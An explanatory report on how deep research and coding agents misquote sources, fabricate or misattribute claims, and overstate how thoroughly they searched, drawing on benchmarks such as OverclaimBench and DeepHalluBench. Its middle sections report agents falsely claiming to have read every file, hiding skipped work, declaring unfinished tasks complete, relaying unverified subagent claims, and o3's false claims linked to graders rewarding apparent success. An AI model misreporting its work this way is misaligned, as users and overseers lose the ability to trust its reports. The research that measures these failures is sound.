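An earlier BBC study of the same four assistants did count individual quotations. Nieman Lab reported that 13% of those attributed to BBC articles were either altered or missing from the article. This figure measures something different from the later study's similar 12%. It represents only eight of 62 quotations, according to *Over half of LLM-written news summaries have "significant issues"*, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 23%.

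None of these rates should be applied to deep research agents. They read more pages per question, which might help, but agents that write from condensed notes could easily put quotation marks around a paraphrase.

### Why these faults escape notice

Link checks miss these faults because they don't compare a claim with the page it cites, and readers are unlikely to do much better. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Those who do click can still miss the error. Graham's altered quotation kept the correct figure for the pay cuts, up to £8,000, so a reader who searched the BBC article for that number would find the real quotation and might not notice that the wording differed.

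The form of a claim probably also discourages checking. Readers are likely to assume that someone looked up a figure as exact as 30.2%, and that words in quotation marks are the source's own. The name of the source matters too. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) reports survey evidence that people's trust in AI answers depends on the news organizations cited. An invented finding is therefore more credible when it is attributed to the BBC than when it has no source. The survey evidence doesn't cover exact figures or quotations, so their effect on readers is a reasonable guess that still needs an experiment.

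## Overstated searches and unwarranted claims that no evidence exists

The invented report on planted roofs overstated its coverage by calling four searches and two opened pages a comprehensive review. If the agent had also tried to open a study of overheated attics, received an error message, and left that out of the report, the omission would have been an undisclosed gap, which can mislead a reader even if every word of the report is true. If the agent had written that no study shows planted roofs making rooms warmer, that would have been an unwarranted absence claim, because failing to find such a study does not show that none exists.

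Overstated coverage and undisclosed gaps are easiest to measure when an agent has a fixed set of documents to read. OverclaimBench, a test published in September 2026, uses such sets, but its subjects were coding agents reviewing files on a computer, not deep research agents searching the web.

### Reviews that skipped some of the files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five review tasks, each ending in a one-page brief. The agents had to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review the configuration of computing infrastructure (100), decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221), check a collection of mathematical proofs (240) and plan a software team's work from its backlog (519). Even the largest collection would have filled only 76% of the smallest context window among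 the eight commercial models, so lack of room can't explain why those models skipped files.

Each model attempted each task 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. The commercial models ran in their makers' coding tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and the four models with downloadable weights ran in Claude Code.

A program then compared the agent's tool log with the files. It counted a file as opened if the agent or one of its subagents had received at least one line that appeared in no other file. This standard is lenient, since one such line is enough for a file of any length. For the incomplete runs, an LLM judge (Claude Opus 4.8) read the agent's final message and saved report alongside the list of unopened files. It decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it, or claimed to have read everything. The task prompts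 had asked the agents to explain how they scoped their reviews, so an agent that didn't mention a gap had also left part of the request unanswered.

In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. It claimed full coverage in 52.8% of these incomplete runs and did not disclose the gap in another 27.5%. Smyth and colleagues call both outcomes misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or 55% of all runs.

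| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap | Incomplete runs: left it undisclosed | Incomplete runs: claimed full coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
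| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |

Grok-4.6 and Claude Fable 5 produced misleading reports at almost the same rate (76% and 75%), but in different ways. Grok-4.6's reports seldom claimed full coverage but usually failed to disclose that coverage was incomplete. Claude Fable 5's reports nearly always described their coverage, usually falsely. A test that counted only false statements would therefore rate Grok-4.6 as far more honest than Claude Fable 5.

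These rates apply to long and tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results worse. The lenient standard, however, misses some shallow reading. Of the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, and none of these could count as overclaiming.

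### Defects that the reviews missed

To test whether the gaps mattered, the researchers had planted one to four serious defects in each collection, including a backup job that reported success while failing and a billing service that stored full payment-card numbers. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had received all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not.

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that left a gap undisclosed missed 42.0%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but they warned their readers. The comparison pools tasks of unequal difficulty, so the false claim may not account for the whole difference. Admissions, for example, were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot.

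Opening a file didn't guarantee that the agent had checked it, either. When the researchers gave a model a single defective proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step correctly and then approved the proof. In those runs, it also claimed to have checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one on file. A deep research agent could do the same with a web page, and its log would show only that it had opened the page.

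### Reviews divided among subagents

Splitting the reading among several agents should improve coverage. In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models on the same tasks, 600 times with instructions to use subagents and 600 times with instructions not to.

| Result | Without subagents | With subagents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
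| Incomplete runs | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading, as a share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading, as a share of all runs | 46% | 31% |

The researchers conclude that subagents increase coverage but do not improve honesty. Reviews that were still incomplete with subagents were indeed misleading more often, but far fewer reviews were incomplete, so a user would receive fewer misleading reports overall. The remaining gaps may also have been smaller and easier for the main agent to overlook.

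An orchestrator can also pass on its subagents' false claims. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

The prompt's wording also seems to matter. Claude Opus 5 used no subagents in the main experiment, where 61 of its 100 runs were incomplete. When the researchers forbade subagents and told the model to do all of the work itself, only 28 were incomplete. The experiment wasn't designed to test this instruction, but the instruction was the only change to the prompt.

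### Obstacles missing from the final message

Some gaps arise because a missing file, a broken search tool or another obstacle blocks the agent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention such obstacles more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's other alignment tests, so a generally better model can still become less open about what went wrong.

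Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI had earlier traced false claims by its o3 model about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to disclose that it skipped part of a task it could have completed.

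The same fault appears outside coding and research. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents on patient cases that take many steps. Two blinded reviewers labelled the agents' closing summaries. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had not achieved all the required outcomes. In 71% of unfinished runs, the agent declared the case finished while required work remained, rather than running out of allowed actions.

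### From a folder of files to the web

The tendency probably carries over to deep research, since similar models write the reports and readers cannot watch them work either. The rates do not, because they depend on knowing how much material there was to check. Smyth and colleagues had the full folder of 240 proofs, so they could tell that an agent had skipped 30, but nobody knows how many web pages bear on whether planted roofs cool a room.

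An auditor can use an agent's log to settle some claims about coverage but not others. If a report says that the agent read 40 articles in full, the auditor can count the pages it opened and see how much text came back. A claim of "comprehensive review" is harder to test because the total number of relevant sources is unknown. The auditor can reject it if the agent opened two pages, but may be unable to judge it if the agent opened 200. A list of sources can also give a false impression of coverage. You.com's deep research mode, for example, listed dozens of pages per answer that it never cited.

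Undisclosed gaps also need a narrower definition for web research. Every web search misses something, so OverclaimBench's rule would count nearly every report without a statement of scope as misleading. A more useful standard would cover only the gaps the agent had reason to know about, such as pages that failed to load, articles it saw only as abstracts, and languages or databases it didn't search.

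Coverage claims in literature reviews are among the easiest to test. In a systematic review, the reviewers normally state which databases they searched and when, and how many records they screened and excluded. If an agent writes that it screened 1,240 records but its log contains only 60 search results, the count is invented. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes the same kind of claim, about a catalogue of passages that did not exist.

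### How agents decide to stop

An agent that finds nothing may have looked in all the likely places, or it may have stopped for some unrelated reason. Studies of other search tasks suggest that agents are poor at judging when they have searched enough. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of shopping agents, both successful and unsuccessful agents often stated that they had searched enough. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times on the hardest tasks. Each time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product when there was a better one further down.

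Agents can also search for too long in the wrong place. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave agents a search tool that kept returning useless results. Agents that knew they had eight actions typically answered on the eighth. With a limit of 16, they typically answered on the 16th, after about twice as many useless searches, and were no more successful. A long search is therefore weak evidence of a thorough one, since its length may only reflect the action limit.

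*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents judge when to stop searching. The team, mostly from Google, wrote 900 questions in 17 fields, and many of the questions require a complete list. One asks for every country with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. To answer, the agent has to decide when its list is complete. If it presents the list as complete, it also implicitly claims that nothing else qualifies.

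The table shows four of the ten systems, which date from 2025. Gupta and colleagues published every column of figures except the third, which is 100% minus the sum of the others.

| System | Exactly right | Complete, with wrong extras | Some right, some missing | Nothing right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 8.1% | 12.6% | 14.1% |
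| o3 deep research | 44.2% | 11.7% | 23.9% | 20.1% |
| o4-mini deep research | 40.4% | 7.8% | 27.7% | 24.2% |

OpenAI's o3 agent gave partly correct but incomplete answers to about a quarter of the questions. A longer search would probably have found many of the missing items. With eight samples per question instead of one, the share of exactly right answers from Google's agent rose from 67% to 86%.

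Gupta and colleagues attribute some of the missing items to stopping early, but they scored only the final answers and had no logs. An agent could also have found the right page and misread it, or been unable to open a file. For example, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet of airport punctuality figures, told the user that it couldn't open Excel files, and stopped. Google's agent had the same problem, but tried other sources and got part of the answer. The benchmark rightly rewards the second approach, but it gives no credit for disclosing the problem, so training an agent only on such scores would do little to encourage disclosure.

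### Questions that have no answer

Zhan and colleagues tested absence claims more directly in DeepHalluBench, the benchmark from their study of agents' research logs. They used 25 difficult questions with known answers and 25 others that they made unanswerable by changing one detail of a solvable question. They changed a date in nine questions, an attribute of a person or thing in another nine, and a quantity or logical relationship in the other seven. A person spent about half an hour on each altered question to confirm that it had no answer.

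Six deep research agents attempted each of the 50 questions twice, and Zhan and colleagues counted a question as correct if either attempt succeeded. This table converts their percentages into numbers of questions:

| Agent | Answerable questions solved (of 25) | Unanswerable questions recognized (of 25) | All reports of no answer (of 50) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Grok | 6 | 2 | 5 |
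| OpenAI | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 8 | 21 |
| Qwen | 0 | 18 | 30 |
| Salesforce | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Google's agent recognized none of the 25 unanswerable questions. It reported no answer seven times, each time for a question that had one. Salesforce's open-source agent recognized 20 of the unanswerable questions but solved none of the answerable ones.

Salesforce's agent nevertheless had the highest overall score, 40%. A program that replied "no answer" to every question would have scored 50% and beaten all six agents. The share of unanswerable questions that an agent recognizes is therefore not informative unless its results on answerable questions are also known.

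When an agent in this test reported that a question had no answer, readers could infer almost nothing about whether one existed. Across all six agents, such reports were correct 55 times out of 114, or 48%. OpenAI's agent did best, at about 64%. Salesforce's agent was correct 20 times out of 40, the rate expected from random guessing, since half the questions had no answer. These figures are approximate because Zhan and colleagues combined two attempts at each question.

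Zhan and colleagues selected the answerable questions partly because two other agents hallucinated heavily on them, so the tested agents would presumably give up less often on ordinary questions. The measure also counts any report of no answer, whether the agent says it couldn't find one or claims that none exists. An agent that can't find an answer can honestly say so, but the claim that none exists would be false for every answerable question.

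The human check has a similar weakness, because half an hour of searching can't completely rule out that some obscure person or event fits the altered question. However, a few such cases would not change the pattern.

### Conclusions drawn from an unrepresentative sample

A report makes a milder absence claim when it says the evidence points one way and mentions no contrary studies. Every citation may be accurate, but the agent may not have opened the contrary studies. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far the documents an agent reads can differ from those available to it.

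Each document received a score between −1 and 1 according to which side of a question it supported and how strongly. The average over a fixed pool of documents represents the available evidence, and the average over the documents the agent opened represents what it saw. Suppose the pool has ten studies of planted roofs. Six found cooler rooms (+1 each) and four found warmer rooms (−1 each), so the pool average is 0.2, a slight lean toward cooling. An agent that opens only three of the studies that found cooler rooms sees an average of 1 and no sign of disagreement.

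In one experiment, researchers connected the public agent Open Deep Research to documents for 36 tasks from PERSPECTRUM, a collection of arguments for and against disputed claims. The search tool ranked supporting documents first in half of the 216 runs and opposing documents first in the other half. After the agent had read two documents, their average stance differed from the average for the whole pool by 0.57. In 49% of cases, the two averages fell into different categories (positive, neutral or negative).

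That is close to a worst case, because the researchers had skewed the rankings and two documents are very few. But the early documents also influenced what the agent did next. Paired runs began with the same query, but by the fourth round 64% of the pairs were using different queries.

The effect was smaller for medical questions. Two small models opened documents over four rounds from a pool of 3,169 studies in published reviews, and their samples differed from the pool average by about 0.17. In another 4,800 runs, the researchers separately varied how the agent chose documents and when it stopped. The effect of document choice was fairly consistent when they repeated a run, but the effect of stopping was not. An agent that searches for longer may therefore keep the same slant if it keeps choosing the same kind of document.

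Xiao and colleagues also propose a correction. A model first predicts the score of every document in the pool. The method then compares the predictions with the actual scores of the documents the agent opened, giving more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to choose. It moderates the result because these weights are erratic when the search is short. In the PERSPECTRUM test, the correction reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. The predictions alone reduced it to 0.24.

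The correction requires a known pool and a record of how likely the agent was to open each document. On the open web, neither exists. The paper's treatment of unreachable documents is more widely applicable. If a share *r* of the pool is out of reach and the reachable documents average *m*, the true average lies between these limits:

lowest = (1 − *r*) × *m* − *r*

highest = (1 − *r*) × *m* + *r*

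Suppose studies of planted roofs are scored from −1 (against a cooling effect) to 1 (for one), and the studies an agent can open average 0.3. If 20% of all the studies are behind paywalls, the true average is between 0.04 and 0.44, so the evidence still favors cooling. If 30% are, the true average is between −0.09 and 0.51, so the evidence could favor either side. An agent that couldn't open a third of the relevant studies should therefore disclose this, however consistent the others were.

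### What an empty search shows

A search that fails to find a study is some evidence that the study does not exist. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the study seemed to exist before the search, and on how likely the search was to find it if it did.

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions like the one about planted roofs that make rooms warmer, a relevant study exists for 50. The agent's search finds an existing study 60% of the time, so it finds 30 and misses 20. It also finds nothing for the 50 questions without a study. So when the search finds nothing, there is a 29% chance (20 of 70) that a relevant study exists.

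In general, if *p* is the chance that a study exists before the search and *d* is the chance that the search would find it, then:

chance that it exists after an empty search = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

| Chance before the search | Search finds 20% | Search finds 60% | Search finds 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 29% | 9% |
| 80% | 76% | 62% | 29% |

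If a relevant study is as likely to exist as not, a search would have to be able to find about 95% of existing studies before an empty result lowered the chance that one exists to 5%. When a study is likely to exist, as on a heavily researched subject, there is still a considerable chance that one exists even after a good search finds nothing.

The 60% is an assumption, but it isn't especially pessimistic, since it falls within the range of Claude Opus 4.8's results in the troponin test. The agent is more likely to find a relevant study if several exist, since it needs only one to avoid falsely claiming that there are none, and less likely if the only study is in another language or behind a paywall.

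A second empty result would reduce the 29% to 14% if that search also had a 60% chance of success and was independent of the first. But an agent that rephrases its query usually consults the same search engine, which may not index the study, so the reduction is usually smaller. A search of a different database would be closer to independent.

A reader can estimate how much an agent could have missed only if the report describes the search. For example, the agent could write, "Four English-language web searches and two opened pages turned up no study of planted roofs that made rooms warmer." Writing "No such study exists" instead leaves out that information and claims more than the search established.

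## Tracing errors through the agent's research log

Unlike the finished report, an agent's trajectory can show where a claim lost its support, or that it never had any.

Take the invented 14% saving in the report on planted roofs. A citation check establishes only that the council's page doesn't contain the figure. The log could reveal any of these histories:

- **Never found:** No retrieved page gave a figure for savings, and 14% first appears in the agent's draft.
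- **Found and ignored:** An engineer's study among the retrieved pages gave a saving of 4%, but the agent didn't use it.
- **Lost on the way:** The engineer's study did give 14%, but the agent's note omitted the study's address, and the agent later credited the number to the council.

More searching would help only if the agent had never found a figure. In the other cases it already had what it needed.

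How often each history occurs seems to depend on the material. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tests agents that investigate computer intrusions, which also requires evidence for each finding. When the agents worked with reduced records, their reports lost support for some of the attacker's actions. In one comparison, the agents had not retrieved sufficient evidence in 72.7% of these cases, and had retrieved it but not cited it in the other 27.3%. When the researchers reduced the records in a different way, the agents had retrieved but not cited the evidence in 55.6% of the cases where support was lost.

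An agent can also retrieve evidence against a claim and make the claim anyway. *DRNOISE* (2026), which exposes agents to misleading documents, examines three runs in which GPT-5.4 gave a planted wrong answer. In one, the agent stopped before its search results had settled the question. In the other two, it had already received a record that refuted its answer. One of those two runs had also turned up a certificate for the correct answer. It took nine searches, compared with five in a run without misleading documents. The researchers picked the three runs as examples, so the runs don't show how common the problem is.

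*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of agent error. "Observation neglect" means overlooking evidence that a search returned, and "premature stopping" means answering before collecting enough evidence. "Synthesis hallucination" means filling a gap in the report from the model's memory, often because the requested structure requires content there. The paper counts blocked pages and malformed tool calls separately, so that a page that fails to load isn't mistaken for bad reasoning.

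A complete log can show that the agent opened a page before writing a sentence, but not that the sentence came from that page. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) notes that responsibility is hard to assign when logs record the exchanges between agents but not which information was used for which output. Auditors usually have to infer the connection by comparing texts.

### The PING categories and the two-round check

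DeepHalluBench, the benchmark by Zhan and colleagues, applies this kind of audit to six deep research agents. It sorts errors into four categories, whose initials spell PING:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | A later step builds on an earlier error | The agent wrongly notes that planted roofs cool only the top floor, then plans more searches about top floors |
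| Intent | The plan departs from the request or ignores one of its conditions | The user asks about summer, but the agent looks for yearly averages |
| Noise-induced | The agent retrieves relevant evidence but doesn't use it | The agent has the engineer's study but ignores it |
| Grounding | A claim lacks support in its cited source or in anything retrieved | The agent credits the 14% saving to the council |

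Zhan and colleagues call all of these errors hallucinations, which is broader than the word's usual meaning, since an agent that overlooks a study hasn't made anything up. Only the grounding category covers fabrication and misattribution.

The commercial products don't supply structured logs, so the team reconstructed them from what the products' web pages displayed. Language models then split each log into individual claims and planned actions. The 20 runs that people later audited averaged about 286 claims and 155 actions each.

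The first round of the grounding check compares each claim in the final report with its cited documents, and each claim in the agent's working notes with everything the agent retrieved. A program cuts the documents into passages of 15 sentences and selects up to five that best match the claim. A small classifier accepts the claim if it is more than 99% confident that a passage supports it. Otherwise an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, decides.

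Claims that fail the first check go to a second round. For cited claims, this round searches all retrieved documents to separate misattribution from fabrication. Working notes need different treatment because they contain remarks such as "the council's report should be checked first", which no web page would confirm. The judge accepts such a remark if it follows from earlier claims that passed the check.

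This procedure gave the right verdict for 95.2% of claims in FEVER, a collection of claims about Wikipedia articles, and 87.3% in SciFact-Open, which uses scientific abstracts. Its accuracy on real research logs is unknown. Two annotators audited how the program had reconstructed and split 20 logs, judged the plans, and linked one error to another, but their listed tasks did not include checking its verdicts on whether sources supported claims.

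Those verdicts could be wrong in either direction. The judge's instructions favor "supported" in doubtful cases, which lowers the error rates. But a claim passes only if a single document supports it, so an accurate sentence that combines two pages may fail. If an agent read a page that the product's website didn't display, anything it took from that page could also look invented.

### Results for six agents

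This table gives the rates as percentages, except for unused evidence, which has a score from 0 to 1:

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Unused evidence (score) | Actions off the request | Conditions ignored | Actions built on an error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
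| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Grok's website doesn't display its plans, so three of its figures are missing.

Zhan and colleagues chose questions that provoke errors, so these rates don't represent everyday use. They ran two other open-source agents on 322 candidate questions, kept the 75 that produced the highest error scores, and added the 25 unanswerable questions described earlier. The rates cover the agents' working notes as well as their reports, so they can't be compared directly with the citation audits.

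The split between fabrication and misattribution is more informative than the totals. The two add up to 22% or 23% for Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen, so these four agents would look equally reliable without the second round. That round showed that about two-thirds of the unsupported claims from OpenAI's agent were fabrications, compared with less than half of those from Perplexity's. Salesforce's agent had the worst total, 32%, but two-thirds of that was misattribution, where the agent had retrieved support for a claim but cited the wrong document.

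The score for unused evidence needs more explanation. The program groups retrieved passages by content and ranks the groups by their relevance to the question. It then gives each ignored group a penalty:

penalty = passages in the group × less relevant groups that the agent used ÷ the group's rank

Suppose the agent has four groups of passages about planted roofs. The most relevant group has three passages and the others have two each. The agent uses the groups ranked second and fourth and ignores the rest. The penalty is 3 × 2 ÷ 1 = 6 points for ignoring the top group and 2 × 1 ÷ 3 = 0.67 for ignoring the third. The worst choice, ignoring the top two groups, would have carried a penalty of 8 points. The agent's score is therefore 6.67 ÷ 8, or 0.83.

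An agent can get a high score even if it read carefully. The ranking measures how closely a passage matches the question, so sensibly skipping a relevant but unreliable page would also raise the agent's score. Low scores can be misleading too. Zhan and colleagues suggest that Salesforce's agent scored 0.10 because it retrieved less material.

### Early and repeated evidence

The agents drew on far fewer passages from the later stages of their research than from the early ones, even when the later pages were more relevant to the question. Zhan and colleagues call this an "anchor effect" and suggest that agents may stop attending to new material once early findings have filled their context.

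That is plausible, but there are more ordinary explanations. Later searches often fill in details, so they would contribute fewer claims anyway. Early documents also influence later searches, as Xiao and colleagues found, so it's hard to separate the effect of the evidence's order from the effect of its content.

The agents were also more likely to use information that several passages repeated. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups, they ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones. The difference appeared in all six agents, although the large groups were only slightly more relevant on average. Zhan and colleagues call this "homogeneity bias".

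The counting method could produce this result without any bias. A group counts as used if the agent used any one of its passages, so a larger group has more chances to count. Suppose that small groups have one passage each and that an agent ignores any given passage 83.6% of the time. It would then ignore both passages in a group of two about 70% of the time (0.836 × 0.836), which is a larger drop than the study found. This calculation treats the agent's choices as independent, which they wouldn't really be, because passages in a group resemble each other. Even so, the comparison doesn't establish that the agent prefers repeated information.

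Such a preference would sometimes be reasonable. If five independent trials find that planted roofs cool a room, an agent should give that result more weight than a single contrary trial. But the preference can mislead the agent when five pages all repeat the same press release.

Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the language model in Salesforce's agent and ran both versions on 20 questions. The measures of early use and repetition hardly changed. The share for early evidence, for example, went from 38.9% to 39.4%. They conclude that these patterns come from how the agent is organized, not from its model. This small experiment supports that conclusion for one agent and two models from the same company. The paper doesn't report whether GPT-5 fabricated less.

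### Errors that seem to lead to other errors

Zhan and colleagues also looked for chains of errors. They linked two false claims if the earlier one implied the later one, and linked a claim to a planned action if the action relied on it. Only the logs of Google's, OpenAI's and Salesforce's agents contained enough detail for this analysis. In Google's and OpenAI's logs, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain occurred in the first third of the run, a pattern the paper calls "early-stage cascading".

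An error that starts a chain comes before the rest of the chain, so it tends to fall early. If two errors occur at random points in a run, the earlier one falls in the first third 56% of the time (1 − ⅔ × ⅔). The published figure is barely higher. A link between two claims also doesn't prove that one led to the other, since the model may have produced both from the same false belief. In the main results, at most 1.8% of any agent's planned actions built on an earlier error.

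For the questions with definite answers, the team asked a language model to find the earliest error that had led to each wrong answer. For most agents, it chose fabrications in the working notes more often than any other kind of error. But the team had told the model that the answer was wrong and given it a list of errors that the program had already flagged, so it could only choose from that list. Such judgments are difficult even with better information. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that all the automatic methods it tested were much less accurate at identifying the faulty step than the faulty agent.

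### Testing one agent against its own inputs

Hirsch and colleagues had more complete logs because they examined three open-source systems: AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. All three use an orchestrator and several researcher agents, so a mistake can enter at many points. The team ran each system on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench and checked whether each agent had faithfully handled the material it received.

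The test treats an agent's inputs as correct. If a researcher agent invents a figure and the orchestrator copies it accurately with its citation, the orchestrator passes. This makes the test practical, because the judge only has to compare a sentence with a few notes instead of hundreds of web pages.

Suppose the orchestrator receives this note about planted roofs:

> Classrooms were 2 °C cooler [council's report]. Cooling bills fell [engineer's study]. Planted roofs last longer than bare ones.

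It could then make four kinds of error:

| Orchestrator's sentence | Error type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classrooms were cooler and quieter [council's report]. | Hallucination | The note doesn't mention noise |
| Planted roofs last longer [council's report]. | Uncited input reliance | The note gives no source for this |
| Cooling bills fell. | Uncited output | The orchestrator dropped the citation |
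| Classrooms were cooler and bills fell [council's report]. | Insufficient citations | The engineer's study is missing |

The judge, GPT-5 mini, checks for these errors in a fixed order. It first copies every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence, and a program confirms that the copies are exact. If the passages together don't fully support the sentence, the judge labels it a hallucination. Otherwise, the judge discards the passages without citations and tests the sentence again. If the sentence fails this second test, the agent relied on uncited input.

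If the sentence passes but has no citation of its own, the judge labels it uncited output. Otherwise, the judge keeps only the passages from sources the sentence cites. If those passages don't support the sentence on their own, the judge labels its citations insufficient. A sentence that passes every test counts as correct.

### Finding the agent to blame

Hirsch and colleagues used the test to measure how often each kind of agent made mistakes, sampling up to ten sentences per task from each kind. They also used it to trace errors in the final reports back to an agent.

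The trace begins with a sentence in the report that needs a citation and lacks adequate support. The program tests the sentence against the orchestrator's inputs. If it finds a fault, it attributes the error to the orchestrator. If not, it moves to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and repeats the test, continuing until it finds a fault or reaches a web page.

| System | Agent | Sampled output with a mistake | Share of blame for errors in reports |
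|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| | Search service, blended answers | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| | Search service, extracts | 3.8% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| | Reporter (drafts the chapters) | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| | Searcher, page summaries | 0.9% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |
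| | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| | Page summaries | 14.9% | 0% |

Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent's figure is low partly because Hirsch and colleagues ignored its citations of internal notes, even where a note had a good source.

Mistakes were least common when systems summarized one page at a time. MS-Agent's page summaries had mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences and TrajectoryKit's in 14.9%. AI-Q's search service combines three pages into one answer, and 62% of its sampled sentences had mistakes. Condensing several pages at once looks riskier, although the three systems also use different models to do it. The comparison also slightly favors single-page summaries, because they can't credit a fact to the wrong page.

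### Does the orchestrator cause 84.7% of the errors?

The program found a fault at the orchestrator for 84.7% of AI-Q's errors. Every trace starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first fault it finds, so some of these errors may have begun with an earlier fault that the program did not reach.

For example, a researcher agent might invent the 14% saving and cite the council's report. If the orchestrator repeats the number but drops the citation, the trace records an uncited output as the orchestrator's error. Restoring the citation would fix that error, but the number would still be invented.

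The mistake rates suggest that this happens often. AI-Q's researchers made mistakes in 70.8% of their sampled sentences but received 14.8% of the blame. The researchers in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit made mistakes in about half of their sampled sentences and received none of the blame.

Roughly 135 of the 236 errors (57%) that the program found in AI-Q's reports could involve a fault before the orchestrator. The program traced 36 errors back that far and attributed the other 200 to the orchestrator. About 60 of those 200 were hallucinations, in which the orchestrator added something its inputs didn't support. The other 140 were citation faults, so the inputs did contain the statement. If 70.8% of the statements behind these faults also had a mistake, about 99 of them had an earlier fault that the program didn't trace. Adding the 36 that it did trace gives the estimate of 135.

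That estimate assumes that the orchestrator used the notes indiscriminately. If it picked out the better parts, the true figure would be lower. But when Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, the share of errors attributed to the researcher agents rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. That share would rise to some extent whenever the orchestrator made fewer errors, but it may also have risen because the orchestrator's errors had been hiding those of the researcher agents.

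The program can also follow the wrong passages. At each step, it follows those the judge identified as support, and the judge chose the same passages as people for 75% of sentences. If mistakes at each step were independent, the program would follow the right passages through two steps only 56% of the time. It is therefore less reliable when it attributes an error to a step far back in the chain than when it attributes one to the orchestrator.

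When the orchestrator handles its inputs correctly, the trace can reveal errors that would otherwise be very hard to explain. Hirsch and colleagues describe three in AI-Q:

- **An invented commitment.** The search service's answer about the US Space Force included a commitment to put tracking data into shared databases, which none of the retrieved pages mentioned. A researcher repeated it and attached real articles, and the orchestrator copied both into the report.
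- **An invented procedure.** A researcher made up commands for scheduling changes to the size of a Google computing cluster and cited Google's real documentation. The orchestrator turned them into a vaguer statement about "managed capabilities" and kept the citation.
- **A wrong source.** A researcher had found figures for pension funds' investments in infrastructure, but credited them to an OECD survey that didn't contain them. The orchestrator repeated the figures with the same citation.

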